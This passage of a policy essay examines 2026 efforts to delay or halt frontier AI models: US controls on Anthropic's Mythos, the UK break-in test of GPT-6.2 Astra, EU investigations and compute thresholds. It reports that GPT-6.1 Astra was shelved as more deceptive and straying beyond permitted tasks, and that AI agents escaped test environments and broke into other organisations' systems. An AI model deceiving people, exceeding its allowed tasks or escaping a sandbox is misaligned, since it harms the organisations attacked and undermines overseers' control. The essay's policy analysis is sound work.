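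Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, he let Anthropic's foreign staff and selected American organisations use Mythos again. On 30 June, he lifted the remaining controls, citing the company's promises to report security risks, disclose malicious use and work with the government on releasing current and future models, as Cybersecurity News (2026) reported. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. The promises may matter more than the filter, because they give officials a say in releasing models that Anthropic has not built yet.

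### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On the day Mythos partly returned, OpenAI announced that its new GPT-5.6 models would go first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Officials had asked for the limit after OpenAI showed them what the models could do. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes this as pressure from the administration. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and expected to release the models more widely within weeks.

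The official reasons are even harder to judge than those for the Fable controls. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber abilities "High" on its own scale, one level below "Critical". Two weeks earlier, an administration official had told Axios that no model except Anthropic's was a national security threat, because none passed the bar Mythos had set. Officials may have thought GPT-5.6 passed that bar, or they may have lowered it, but they published no test result that shows which.

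In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration would not publish its framework for early access. People briefed on the text said it covers closed models (those whose developers do not release the underlying files) if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. The text does not clearly define either condition, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Several officials take part in each review, so no single office is responsible for the result. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published on the legal site Lawfare, still could not establish which models the framework covered or who had seen it.

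Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also considers the framework voluntary in name only. This is plausible, since a company that saw a rival lose its best product overnight in the June shutdown will probably agree to a 30-day review. But the system has so far delayed American models without keeping them off the market. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and both are more capable than the models officials held back in June.

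### The British test of December

The best-documented official finding of danger in 2026 came from the UK AI Security Institute, which published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 1 December. The paper reports how OpenAI's models performed against Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The institute's staff had reviewed the network's security and had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol, whose release the US government had limited in June, never broke in.

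Twelve successes in 12 attempts show that the result was not a fluke, but not that the model always succeeds. A model with a 78 per cent success rate would still succeed in all 12 attempts about 5 per cent of the time. The test conditions were a more serious limitation. The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the models a head start. The test therefore measured what the underlying model could do, but the danger to a real company also depends on whether an attacker can get past the safeguards and whether anyone notices the intrusion.

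Those safeguards are good but imperfect. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests in a set of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got past the model itself, although OpenAI's other layers of monitoring may catch them.

The British government responded with advice. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the National Cyber Security Centre called on organisations to prepare. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the centre advised them to reassess their resilience now. Nobody made OpenAI withdraw either model. The institute cannot order a withdrawal, and GPT-6.2 Astra was already on sale.

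Amazon's report had described flaws that weaker models could also find, and it led to a worldwide shutdown within a day. The British institute showed a much more dangerous ability in a planned, published test, but every model stayed available. The outcomes differed mainly because of who received the finding. Amazon took its report directly to officials who believed they had the power to act and were already in a dispute with the company concerned.

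OpenAI had also expected something like the British result. In August it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest danger level on its own scale, which includes finding and exploiting serious unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. It then strengthened the safeguards and released the model, which its rules allow even at that level if the company thinks its protections are good enough.

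### A release that OpenAI cancelled itself

OpenAI did stop one release for safety reasons. In September, Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do.

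Unlike Lutnick in June, OpenAI had the full test results and undisputed authority over the product, and it could act before any customer depended on the model. But outsiders had to rely on the company's summary, and a company that sets its own standard can relax it when a competitor gets ahead. The decision had little effect on research, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about a month after GPT-6.1 had been due.

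### Europe's powers and the summer's escapes

The European Union has the clearest legal power to act on a finding of danger. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For the leading developers, which all have turnovers above €500 million, the maximum is 3 per cent.

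The Commission may soon use these powers. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed a similar case in August, in which an outside testing firm's mistake gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model access to the internet. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) also names Google and says that most of the models broke in by basic means.

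Rules that only control releases would not have prevented these incidents, because the models did the damage while their developers were still testing them. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act has this gap because it exempts research. If they are right, the Commission could keep a model off the European market but could do little about how a company tests it beforehand.

| Action in 2026 | Effect on release | Effect on training | Effect on research money |
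|---|---|---|---|
| US order and framework | Up to 30 days' delay, by agreement | None | None |
| US controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Withdrawn for up to 19 days | No limit, but foreign staff lost the use of both models | None |
| Limited start for GPT-5.6 | Selected partners first | None | None |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | None visible | None |
| UK cyber test | None | None | None |
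| Planned EU investigations | Could restrict sales | Uncertain | Possible fines |

The June controls came closest to interrupting research. Many of Anthropic's staff are foreign nationals, who could not use Mythos for two weeks. Anthropic relies heavily on its models to write code, so this must have slowed some projects, but the researchers still had the company's other models. Anthropic's record share sale in November suggests that the controls did no lasting harm to its finances.

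### Why a limit on training is harder

One drawback of using capability tests to stop training is that developers have to train a model before anyone can test it. They can test unfinished versions, but a government would have to trust them to report the results or put its own testers inside the company. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, proposes requiring companies to disclose any system at or above the classified threshold, whatever its stage of development.

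The usual alternative is to limit the computing used in training. A regulator can measure this and a developer knows it in advance, as Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* explains. California's frontier AI law, passed in 2025, uses this approach and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Such limits may miss much of the progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He also reported that better methods had contributed more than extra computing to the recent growth in ability.

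*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues (December 2025), put the gain from better methods at about sixfold a year. If that rate continues, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability after t years is:

C(t) = C₀ ÷ 6ᵗ

Here C₀ is the amount needed at the start. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after. By then, a fixed limit of 10²⁶ would allow a model that would take 36 times that much computing with today's methods. A regulator could lower the limit sixfold every year to keep up, but it would soon be regulating universities and small companies as well as the leading developers.

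A limit on computing would still slow the field. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test new methods as well as to train the final model. A cap on a company's total computing would restrict those experiments, unlike a cap on each training run. Kaplan's company would be subject to either cap, and developers rarely publish their totals, so a government would want to check the figures itself before choosing between the two.

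### China, the companies and the public

Rivalry with China is the main political obstacle to a longer halt. Stratfor argued in June that limiting American releases would slow innovation at home and help Chinese companies sell competing models. The American framework does not cover those companies, and it leaves out open models, which include the best Chinese ones. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

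CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier. The 19 days without Fable came to about 8 per cent of that lead, but Anthropic could keep training throughout. An eight-month halt to all American training would erase the lead if Chinese developers kept going at the same speed. They might not, because American export controls limit their access to chips and they learn a good deal from American models.

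Some of the companies say they would welcome a slower pace if everyone kept to it. On 4 June, Anthropic published an essay describing how much of its research is already done by AI, and argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. The company would not pause alone, because the least cautious developers could then catch up. But an agreement among the companies carries a legal risk. The Associated Press reported that on 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

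Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the idea in November, most opposed a formal exemption but said they would welcome guidance from regulators. A government order to slow down would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring.

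The public appears to favour AI rules, but that is weaker than favouring a halt. In a Gallup poll published in 2025, 80 per cent of American adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. Gallup did not ask them to weigh a specific pause against losing ground to China. Voters have been more forceful about data centres, as November's elections in Texas and Georgia showed.

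Campaigners have proposed pauses that do not depend on a test result. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks, called for a six-month pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, but developers carried on. In October 2025 the institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. In Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have drafted a more modest bill that would require independent audits of frontier developers. It would also override state and local laws on developing AI, leaving decisions about training largely to the federal government.

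### The case for letting tests trigger a halt

The speed of progress is the best reason to agree in advance that a certain test result will stop a release or a training run. The British institute built Zero Energy as its hardest test and acknowledged that the pace of progress had surprised it, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). If models can go from no successes to 12 out of 12 within one or two generations, a government that waits for real attacks before writing its rules will probably be too late, especially for open models, which nobody can withdraw once they are published.

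Without an agreed test, officials have to improvise, as they did overnight in June. With a published threshold, Anthropic would have known before the release what Fable had to pass, Amazon would have had somewhere to send its report, and the government would have had to show that the report met the standard. Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent and based on technical facts. It has a commercial interest in predictable rules, but so do its customers, who had no warning before they lost a product they were using.

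Developers also face a conflict of interest. OpenAI itself decided that its safeguards were good enough to release a model for which it could not rule out "Critical" abilities. It may well have been right, and it sometimes decides the other way, as when it shelved GPT-6.1. But a company with enormous computing bills has a strong reason to decide doubtful cases in favour of release.

### The case against

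The tests measure ability, which is a poor guide to harm. Martin reported in September that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June and that nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it. Moussouris argued that defenders need AI models to do exactly what Amazon's researchers had asked of Fable, and more than 100 security researchers objected to the June controls for the same reason. Halting models because of their cyber ability would take the best tools away from the people repairing hospitals' and banks' systems, while attackers could use whatever open model was available.

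The lack of attacks so far is only modestly reassuring, because the models that beat Zero Energy are new and Britain's cyber officials expect attackers to gain more from AI than defenders do. But the objection about defenders remains strong, and it supports a limited release to trusted users rather than a complete halt. Anthropic released Mythos this way, and the US government asked OpenAI to do the same with GPT-5.6.

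A threshold must also be neither too strict nor too loose. Anthropic warned that if one narrow way around a model's safeguards were enough for a recall, no frontier developer could release anything, since nobody knows how to make safeguards perfect. A threshold that allowed for imperfect safeguards would need some measure of how serious each failure is. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a standard for this, based on how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's discovery would have scored low on at least the first criterion. However, the four companies would themselves have to follow the standard they are writing, which gives them a conflict of interest.

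Many critics worry most about who would control the power to shut off AI models. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that the administration had already quarrelled with Anthropic in February, and that the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk, which it had never done to an American firm. Without published criteria, nobody can be sure whether the June controls had anything to do with that quarrel. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that any power to block releases will eventually become a political weapon. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises a related argument by Alan Rozenshtein in Lawfare that the government has great power over frontier models and no coherent rules for when to use it.

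These objections are stronger against a secret, discretionary power than against a test with published rules, an independent tester and a right of appeal. Congress would have to create most of these safeguards. It would also have to address a perverse incentive, because a company that tests its models thoroughly and reports what it finds is more likely to trigger a halt than one that does not look for dangers. The European investigations will be an early example of this problem, since they concern break-ins that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed themselves.
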